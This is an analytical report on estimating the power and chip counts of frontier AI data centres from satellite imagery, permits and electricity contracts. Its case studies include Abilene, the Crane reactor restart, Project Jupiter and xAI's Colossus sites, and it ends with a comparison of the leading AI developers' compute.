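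A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite arrive often and are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. At Abilene, such images show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which identifies them as air-cooled chillers.

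Permits provide some details that the images don't show. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit lists the number and power of the generators allowed. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though at the largest sites it increasingly falls short. Permit applications can also contain blueprints, as the one for Abilene's first two buildings does, or details of gas turbines like those that help power the site. Permits record plans, which can change, so images are better evidence of what a company has installed.

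### From fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer comes out as heat, so the amount of heat a site can remove is a guide to the power it can use. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then turn cooling into power:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

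facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the power used by a whole site to the power used by its computers. The analysts normally assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and 1.4 for everyone else.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, allows a check on the first step. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. Separately, a permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Engineers convert water flow into heat using the cooling-tower ton, which corresponds to 3 gallons a minute and equals 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts:

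144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling-tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 million watts, or 211.7 MW

The two results differ by about 0.6 per cent, but both measure cooling, which falls between IT power and facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the cooling overhead must be between 1 and 1.2. The computers in the Omaha building can therefore draw between about 175 and 210 MW, so even a near-perfect cooling estimate leaves their power uncertain within that range.

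The next formula estimates the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside an AI server, and IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside it. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, the kind that Crusoe planned for Abilene, the two overheads multiply to about 1.74. Nvidia rates each chip in these systems at up to 1,200 watts. One Abilene building has 103 MW of IT power, which gives:

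103,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 49,300 chips

Crusoe had announced up to 50,000 chips per building. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so a full building provides roughly 127,000 H100e and eight provide about a million.

Oracle's deliveries offer another check. The company installed 131,000 chips at Abilene between June and August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. The two quarters total about 200,000 chips, enough for four buildings, which is the number Oracle had finished in roughly that period.

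The type of chip in a building is often undisclosed, so the analysts look at which chips its owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For a Google site that started up in early 2026, for example, they assume a mixture of two generations of Google's TPUs. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the type or number of chips inside, or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Heim and Pilz are right about the chips, which analysts identify from sales records, but the Omaha check suggests that they were too pessimistic about power, at least for buildings with visible cooling.

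The cost estimates are even rougher. The model assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. That puts construction at Abilene at just under $10 billion, well below the joint venture's $15 billion. The two figures may not cover the same items, but the gap is a reason to treat the model's cost estimates for any single site with caution.

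### Six answers for one building

Epoch AI compared six sources on the facility power of each building at Abilene. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others were estimates from the cooling and chip models. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent.

Other numbers support that choice. Eight buildings at 147 MW would need 1,176 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that Crusoe announced, whereas at 190 MW they would need more than 1.5 GW. And 147 MW is about 1.4 times the 103 MW of IT power, the usual ratio for a site not run by a hyperscaler. But Crusoe published both the power capacity and the number of chips, so estimates that start from either figure depend on the same company. The images of cooling equipment are more valuable because they are evidence that doesn't come from Crusoe.

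### How often the estimates are wrong

An estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is about 71 to 140 MW. In the two cases where the analysts obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. In the other cases, its predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips. These results somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the analysts adjusted the model using the same reference data.

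The worst published mistake came from misidentifying the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. The analysts used their model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the estimate for Meta's Prometheus site fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e after an industry expert explained that several buildings should not have been counted, including one that was not for AI.

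At Abilene, dates have been harder to estimate than power. Images show when a building looks finished, but technicians may still need months to install and test the chips.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Compute (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | State building filing and satellite images |
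| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Finished exteriors and a later statement by Oracle |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's call with investors |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Comparison with the pace of earlier buildings |

In mid-April 2026 Epoch AI's analysts believed that four buildings were running. Days later Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two, and Epoch AI changed its date for the third and fourth to late May. That may still have been too early. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, another firm that tracks construction from satellite images, reported that those two buildings were still not online in June. Oracle's deliveries between March and May came to about 69,000 chips, fewer than the 100,000 that two buildings need, although some chips may have arrived earlier.

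The delay also affects the estimate for the last two buildings. In March 2026 building 8 looked about as complete as building 3 had in September 2025. The analysts assumed that building 3 had taken seven more months to start up, so they added seven months to March and estimated early November. But their revised date for building 3 makes the wait eight months, which would move the estimate to late November, and Cleanview's account would move it to December. Abilene's working IT power is therefore at least 618 MW and perhaps 824 MW.

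Forecasts have a mixed record too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which launched the database, forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. Reaching 1 GW takes seven buildings at 147 MW each, so the site was at least two months late. The same article forecast that SpaceX's Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated 1,475,000 in late November.

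Thermal images can settle some doubts about when a data centre began operating. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that the firm flew drones with thermal cameras over Abilene to confirm that the first two units were operating. SynMax sells this service, so it has an interest in stressing what satellites miss, but the physical reasoning is sound, because working computers give off much more heat than idle ones.

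The method also misses many sites. When the database launched in November 2025, it held 13 sites and covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. As of 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest may be in sites below 100 MW, which attract less attention. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside, and permits may be hard to find outside the United States.

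### What OpenAI's own figures add

A company's total compute is harder to observe than one building, because it may rent space in dozens of places. OpenAI has disclosed its own total in units of power. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave figures for three years as the company's finance chief. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) then converted them into compute:

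| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated compute (H100e) | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 kilowatts |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 kilowatts |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1.1 kilowatts |

OpenAI's power rose 9.5-fold in two years and its compute about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. Converting power to compute requires assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using, so the 2025 figure has a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e. At that point Abilene had two working buildings and supplied about 15 per cent of the total. Because most of OpenAI's compute was elsewhere, its overall position could not be inferred from even a perfect estimate of Abilene, its best-known site. Friar describes OpenAI's approach as "partnering rather than owning".

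Individual sites are growing nearly as fast. Since August 2024, the compute of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch fitted an exponential trend to the ten successive record-holders. When it randomly varied the data to reflect errors, most of the results lay between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found a doubling time of nine months, using public reports that covered only 10 to 20 per cent of capacity.

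The record for power has doubled more slowly, about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Better chips account for most of the difference. Ranking sites by power can give a different order from ranking them by compute. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, because it uses different chips. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several very large projects are due to open.

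### What construction cannot show

A data centre's appearance does not show who uses it. Cloud companies often keep their contracts with AI developers secret, and a change of tenant may not alter anything visible from above. For example, SpaceX's AI division owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, but Anthropic uses it. Analysts know that OpenAI uses the Abilene site because the companies involved have said so.

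Images also don't show how hard the chips are working or what they are doing. Large AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, because of maintenance and idle time. The same chips can be used to train a model at night and serve customers the next morning. Oracle, rather than any satellite image, provided good evidence that Abilene has been used for training when it told investors that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI as a whole divided its compute roughly equally between research and inference in 2025. Even if all the chips at a site are used for training, the developer may split them between several jobs or link them with other campuses for a single large one.

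The quality of a model is even harder to judge from what is visible at the site. California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Abilene's chips could perform that many in about 14 hours at full speed, or in less than two days at a third of that speed. A site this size can therefore run many experiments and repeat failed training runs, but outsiders cannot tell from its size whether the researchers chose good experiments or good data.

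These limits also apply to a secret government programme. A new site as large as Abilene would be difficult to hide in the United States, because analysts could spot the cleared land, the cooling equipment and the substation. But a government that rented existing buildings through a contractor might leave no visible sign. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using satellite images to help verify future international agreements on AI. The images would be much more useful for verifying a limit on building large data centres than a limit on what developers train inside them.

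## Electricity deals for data centres: what a signed contract shows

A company has to arrange electricity before its data centre can run, often years before the building is visible from above, so power deals can give outsiders an early view of its plans. But a headline about "securing a gigawatt" may refer to anything from an inexpensive filing to a power plant already running beside the data centre.

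### Four ways to secure power

A developer requesting a grid connection asks a utility or grid operator to study whether the network can supply a certain load at a certain place. The developer pays a fee and perhaps a deposit, and can usually withdraw. The request shows that someone is considering the site.

In a utility service agreement, the utility commits to supplying up to a stated load from a stated date, and the customer often pays for new equipment and guarantees a minimum bill. Since 2025, for example, the utility AEP Ohio has required new large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted power for up to 12 years. A company that contracts for 500 MW there must pay for 425 MW even if it uses none.

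A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy the output of a power plant, which may be hundreds of miles from the buyer's data centres. Many such contracts move only money:

buyer's payment = (agreed price − market price) × electricity generated

If the agreed price is $90 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $60, the buyer pays the plant's owner $30 for every megawatt-hour generated. If the market price rises to $110, the owner pays the buyer $20 per megawatt-hour. This gives the owner a steady income, which helps it finance the plant. The buyer's data centres still draw ordinary power from their local grid.

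A data centre with on-site generation has its own turbines, engines or fuel cells, so it does not have to wait for a grid connection. It still needs fuel and usually an air permit.

| Arrangement | How firmly it binds the buyer | How soon it delivers | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power purchase agreement | 1st: often 15 to 20 years of payments | 3rd: years, if the plant is new or closed | Long-term demand, but seldom a particular site |
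| Utility service agreement | 2nd: minimum bills, often for a decade | 2nd: one to several years | A site, a maximum load and a start date |
| On-site generation | 3rd if rented, higher if bought | 1st: sometimes within months | A site and its generating capacity |
| Request to connect | 4th: a fee or deposit | 4th: nothing until an agreement follows | A site under consideration |

The order is a rule of thumb. A company that buys a large power plant for its own site may have more at stake than one that signs a purchase agreement, whereas rented turbines can be taken away by lorry.

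### Microsoft and the reactor at Three Mile Island

In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania for 20 years. The owner, Constellation Energy, had shut the reactor, Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, in 2019 because it was losing money. The 1979 accident destroyed the neighbouring Unit 2. Constellation renamed the 835 MW plant the Crane Clean Energy Center and originally planned to restart it in 2028. By June 2026 it was aiming to generate power before the end of 2027, according to *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (Acharya, 2026).

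The contract gave Constellation a customer, but the restart also depends on regulators. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). These rights cover about 91 per cent of Crane's capacity and allow the grid operator to count on that output at times of peak demand.

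In September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department's financing office found that the restart would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026)). The financing office was involved because the department had agreed to lend Constellation $1 billion for the project. Microsoft's contract therefore depends partly on a government loan, though the loan gives the government no say in Microsoft's AI research.

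The owners of two other closed American plants, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, are also trying to restart them. All three restarts follow the same federal procedure, according to Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*. As of October, no commercial reactor was known to have generated power again after its owner had begun to decommission it, according to The Express' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). Microsoft's contract is more than two years old and has yet to supply any electricity.

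If the Crane reactor restarts, it will supply PJM, a grid that serves all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, rather than a particular Microsoft building. Microsoft will count the output against the electricity its data centres on that grid use. The deal is good evidence that Microsoft expects to need a lot of electricity in the region for decades, but it doesn't reliably show how many chips the company will have there in 2027. The data centres could run without Crane, and the reactor could restart even if no new data centres were built.

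Some nuclear deals carry less risk of delay. Google and Constellation have a $4.3 billion agreement that will add 890 MW by upgrading existing reactors, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*. That is slightly more power than Crane is expected to supply, and it does not require reopening a closed plant. Other deals add almost no new supply. In 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton reactor in Illinois, which was already running, so most of the deal's 1,121 MW was already on the grid.

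### The Stargate site in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in Doña Ana County, is nearly the opposite of the Crane deal, because its power plant would serve almost nothing but one data centre. The developers have talked of investing up to $165 billion in four buildings, where Oracle would run computers for OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). The plant would have 2.45 GW of fuel cells, about three times Crane's capacity.

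Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Robin (2026), who heads infrastructure planning at Oracle's cloud business, writes in *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan* that they replaced the gas turbines and diesel generators in the original plan, and that Oracle expects them to emit about 92 per cent less nitrogen oxide. The data centre cannot run without gas because the site's only grid connection, Robin writes, will be a small substation, mainly for the office building and for testing equipment.

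The gas is supposed to come through a new 17-mile pipeline that would cost about $60 million. The federal government approved 16 miles of it in May after a 14-day review under emergency procedures, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*. But about 0.6 miles would cross land that New Mexico holds in trust for its schools and hospitals. KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026) reported that the state's elected land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission on 20 March. She refused again in July. Her reasons included greenhouse gas emissions and the strain on the state's water, according to the New Mexico State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request* (2026). In August the pipeline company told FERC that it expected to start deliveries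 on 1 February 2027 instead of 15 August 2026.

The size of the pipeline shows how much depends on it. It would carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, and a dekatherm contains about 293 kilowatt-hours of heat:

400,000 × 293 kilowatt-hours ÷ 24 hours ≈ 4.9 million kilowatts, or 4.9 GW of heat

Fuel cells convert roughly half of that heat into electricity, which gives about 2.4 GW. The pipeline would therefore supply almost exactly what the whole plant needs at full output.

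Oracle has considered bringing in gas by road instead of by pipeline, according to *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). The pipeline would carry 400 million cubic feet a day, and a large tanker of liquefied gas carries the equivalent of roughly 0.8 million, so replacing the pipeline would take about 500 deliveries a day, or one every three minutes. Trucked gas might start up the first part of the site, but it is not a realistic way to run all of it.

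The fuel cells also need a state air permit. The New Mexico Supreme Court paused the case and refused a request to resume part of it (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*). The same article gave 23 November as the deadline for a decision. The court unanimously lifted the pause on 17 September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). In October, officials' emails showed that independent modelling had found more pollution than the developers predicted. Oracle then promised to cut the site's emissions by more than 30 per cent (Heatmap News, 2026, *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case*). Searchlight New Mexico reported that the timetable looked unrealistic by the end of the month, but that neither the state's environment department nor the hearing officer would officially say so (2026, *Tensions increase over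 tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit*).

The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, also challenged FERC's environmental review of the pipeline on 5 October because it had left out the data centre's emissions. He wrote that the project "cannot function without the pipeline" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*).

Equipment orders offer only limited reassurance. The Next Web reports that Oracle expanded its order with the manufacturer, Bloom Energy, to 2.8 GW. But *Trading & Risk*, a blog by the energy research firm Enverus, mentions a force majeure at the project, meaning that a party has cited events beyond its control to excuse a failure to perform. Enverus sees a material risk to the schedule for 2.4 GW of Bloom's deliveries. Its brief notice is weaker evidence than the pipeline company's filing, but both point to delay.

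President Trump has backed Stargate since its launch, and federal officials approved most of the pipeline's route in two weeks. But a state official has held up the project by refusing access to 0.6 miles of land. A state land office with no role in AI therefore has some power to stop Project Jupiter, a frontier data centre.

### Gas turbines around Memphis

Oracle is waiting for permission to generate power in New Mexico, whereas Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, generated power in Memphis before it obtained its permit.

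xAI opened its Colossus 1 data centre in a former appliance factory in 2024. The local grid could not immediately supply enough electricity, so the company brought in mobile gas turbines. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, photographed 35 of them from the air, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. None had an air permit. Local officials argued that temporary turbines could run for up to 364 days without one, while the group's lawyers said that the Clean Air Act allowed no such exception. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 MW, valid until 2 January 2027.

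In June 2025 the site may have had more than 400 MW of gas power, but anyone relying on the permits would have concluded that it had none. The later permit was also a poor guide to the site's total power, because by then the site had a substation and could draw on the grid. An air permit limits the emissions of the machines it lists and does not cover power from elsewhere.

The same problem arises at Colossus 2, whose turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators approved 41 turbines there in March 2026, with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW. Epoch AI estimates the data centre's computing capacity at nearly 1.5 million H100e. If its chips are as efficient as those at Abilene, the computers alone would need about 1.2 GW, and the whole site would need nearly 1.7 GW with cooling and losses. The roughly 0.5 GW beyond the turbines' capacity would have to come from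 the grid, batteries or other generators.

SpaceX's approach delivered power sooner than either of the other two deals, but it shifted risk to people living near the Memphis turbines, who breathed the exhaust before regulators had ruled on it. Under the other deals, Microsoft pays for Crane's output only if the reactor runs, and Oracle may have to wait for its gas.

### From contracted megawatts to chips

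Project Jupiter is the best of these cases for estimating compute from a power deal, because its fuel cells would feed only one site. The first step is to convert its facility power into IT power, with the same peak PUE of 1.4 as at Abilene:

IT power = 2,450 MW ÷ 1.4 = 1,750 MW

The other 700 MW goes to cooling and losses. At Abilene, each H100e takes about 811 watts of IT power. At the same rate, Project Jupiter would have:

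1,750,000,000 watts ÷ 811 watts ≈ 2.2 million H100e

That is a little more than twice Abilene's compute. But this estimate assumes that the computers need all the power the fuel cells can produce, and Robin writes that the plant has "substantial redundancy" and that the project "doesn't need all of it". Oracle has not published how much of the capacity is reserve. If it were a fifth, 1,400 MW would be left for the computers.

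The choice of chip matters even more. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips each perform nearly nine times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. If each Rubin chip draws 2,300 watts and the overheads are the same as at Abilene, an H100e takes about 450 watts.

| Chips installed | IT power per H100e | Compute with no reserve | Compute with a one-fifth reserve |
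|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (on sale since 2022) | 1,275 watts | 1.4 million H100e | 1.1 million H100e |
| GB200 (as at Abilene) | 811 watts | 2.2 million H100e | 1.7 million H100e |
| Rubin | about 450 watts | 3.9 million H100e | 3.1 million H100e |

Developers would not fill a new site with H100s in 2027, so the plausible range is about 1.7 to 3.9 million H100 equivalents. The same power contract could support more than twice as much compute at the top of that range as at the bottom.

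Until the gas is delivered, the site has almost no compute, even with a signed contract. But a site that opens later can use better chips. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute OpenAI got from each watt grew about 1.3-fold a year. If that trend continued, a year's delay would eventually give the site roughly 30 per cent more compute from the same power supply. OpenAI could still lose its place at the frontier, since rivals would be using their own chips in the meantime.

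By the same calculation, Crane's 835 MW could in principle support about 740,000 H100e of the Abilene type. That number looks precise but is misleading, because the contract doesn't commit Microsoft to installing any of them.

### Requests that never become data centres

Totals based on connection requests are the largest and least reliable. A developer that wants one data centre may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it can connect first. If it asks four utilities for 500 MW each, their combined forecasts will show 2 GW of new demand, although it wants only 500 MW. Other applicants have no tenant and hope to sell their place in the queue to someone who does.

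By late 2025, large customers in Texas had asked to connect more than 200 GW to the state's main grid, whose record peak demand was about 85 GW. Most of the requests came from data centres. A state law passed that year made large applicants pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclose whether they had similar requests elsewhere in Texas, but not whether they had filed duplicates in other states.

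Before AEP Ohio introduced minimum bills, data centre developers had asked it for about 30 GW. Afterwards the total fell to about 13 GW. The drop suggests that a request without a financial commitment is weak evidence of a future data centre. It does not prove that all 17 GW was speculative, because some of the developers who withdrew may have had real projects that the new terms made too expensive.

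A firm contract can also mislead because the company that buys the power may not be the one that develops AI with it. Microsoft rents computing power to thousands of customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with its own AI models. The power it secures could support any of them, or ordinary email and file storage. Oracle's power in New Mexico is meant for OpenAI, and Anthropic uses Colossus 1. Ranking companies by their total power deals would therefore list those that rent out computing power. Identifying the developers that benefit also requires the leases.

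### Why signed power may not arrive

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, expects the growth of data centres to run into physical limits. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is an average of about 114 GW, compared with 55 GW in 2025, and AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase.

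The agency lists slow grid connections as a constraint, along with shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip. A site may therefore have a signed service agreement but no transformer, or a working substation but too few chips. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids can now support, and the agency does not expect all of them to go ahead.

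On-site generation avoids the queue for a grid connection, which helps to explain why Oracle and SpaceX chose it. But projects can then be delayed by gas pipelines, air permits and the supply of turbines and fuel cells. The New Mexico project had ordered its equipment and obtained its federal land permit, but still had no firm date for its gas.

Local opposition to data centres is a growing obstacle. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on them, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly every one, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The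 measures covered a small part of the country, and developers can move to places with less opposition, but a new site may mean a new place in the queue for power.

The damage such a vote would do to a power deal depends on the type of contract. If a town on the PJM grid rejected a Microsoft data centre, the company could still count Crane's output against its consumption elsewhere on the grid. A service agreement is tied to one address, so the customer might owe minimum payments for a building it could not construct. Project Jupiter's owners would find it hardest to adapt. Robin writes that Oracle would like to sell spare electricity to the region, but the site has no grid connection large enough to carry it.

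## SpaceX, Anthropic and Google: why the largest owner of chips need not have the best model

Elon Musk's company xAI built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to catch up with OpenAI. Anthropic, another competitor, now rents all of it. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, gets more than half its revenue from its AI division, largely by renting out chips, but its own models trail those of Anthropic, its main tenant.

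### How SpaceX became Anthropic's landlord

xAI got the first part of Colossus 1 running in 122 days in 2024, when a site of that size normally takes years. 李, in *从拒绝到加码*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, describes robots laying cables and contractors working up to 16 hours a day to assemble prefabricated parts. By the end of 2025 the site held 230,000 Nvidia chips, or about 276,000 H100e, and a second Memphis site, Colossus 2, had opened with another 110,000 newer chips.

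But xAI had trouble using what it had built. Utilisation at Colossus was below 40 per cent in 2025, according to 李. That number is ambiguous, because engineers also use "utilisation" for the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, and 40 per cent would be normal by that measure. Executives clearly thought they had chips to spare, though, because they proposed renting some out. Musk refused because he worried that nobody would take xAI seriously as an AI laboratory if it became a cloud company.

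He changed his mind in the spring of 2026. The older H100s at Colossus 1 were inefficient for training Grok, xAI's model. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that engineers also ran into delays and mismatched chips when they tried to link the site to SpaceX's other data centres. A large training run divides one calculation among many chips that must keep exchanging results, so a slow link or a slow group of chips holds up the rest. A tenant that uses Colossus 1 without linking it to other sites avoids this problem.

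Anthropic, meanwhile, was short of compute. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how it had begun to count usage more heavily against subscribers' limits between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when Europeans and Americans were both at work. In May it agreed to rent Colossus 1. Musk told his engineers that the arrangement was temporary, but five months later it had more than doubled in size. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms in the two companies' stock market filings:

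| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total to 2029 | about $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for giving notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice, for either side | 90 days | 90 days |

The widely reported price of $15 billion a year comes from the June terms. From December 2026 the annual rate is about $37 billion.

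Google rents from SpaceX too. It is paying $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 chips. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and a month has about 730 hours:

$920,000,000 ÷ (280,000 × 730) ≈ $4.50 per H100e-hour

In August 2025 the going rate on a three-year contract was $1.30 to $1.60. By May rental prices had risen, but by far less than threefold. Google already owned more AI chips than any other company and was still willing to pay a steep premium for more.

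Musk has been frank about why he rents to competitors. In July he called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI", a year after doubting that it could ever win. 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that in August he briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred of his AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete" and warned that anyone who wasted chips could be fired. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A chief executive has little reason to criticise his own unreleased product, so the admission is fairly strong evidence that Grok 4.8 is the weaker model.

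In August, however, Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place, with 59 points each, on an Artificial Analysis index of how well models use tools and carry out long tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026).

### How much compute each developer uses

The best public comparison of the leading developers' compute is for December 2025. Epoch AI counts everything a developer uses for research, training and inference, whether it owns the chips or rents them:

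| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals differ in width because the analysts had different evidence for each company. SpaceX's is the narrowest because its filings and public statements give the number of chips at Colossus. The analysts added these up (554,000 H100e) and allowed about 61,000 more for other sites and rented chips. The median in the documentation is slightly higher, at 635,000, and allows for some chance that part of an expansion at Colossus 2 was already running.

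For OpenAI, the analysts converted the power capacity that the company had disclosed into H100e. They also divided its reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by plausible rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, only 6 per cent below the first estimate.

Anthropic had disclosed no such figure, so they started from a leaked OpenAI memo to investors that put its rival's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to make Anthropic look small, and the analysts widened the interval accordingly. They assumed that about half the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips, at about 977. The average is roughly 865:

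1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, offers some support for the memo's figures. It had about 470,000 H100e at the time, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere. But Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, while its power, according to the memo, was about 74 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap, but the memo might also have been wrong.

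Google DeepMind is the hardest case because Google doesn't publish its laboratory's share of its chips. The estimate begins with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69 per cent of it was installed and running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute goes to the cloud business. That half includes businesses' use of Gemini, DeepMind's model, as well as chips rented to outsiders, so the analysts credit DeepMind with 35 per cent of it. They credit DeepMind with 57 per cent of the other half, which also runs advertising and search:

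DeepMind's share = (0.5 × 0.35) + (0.5 × 0.57) = 0.46

3.42 million × 0.46 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

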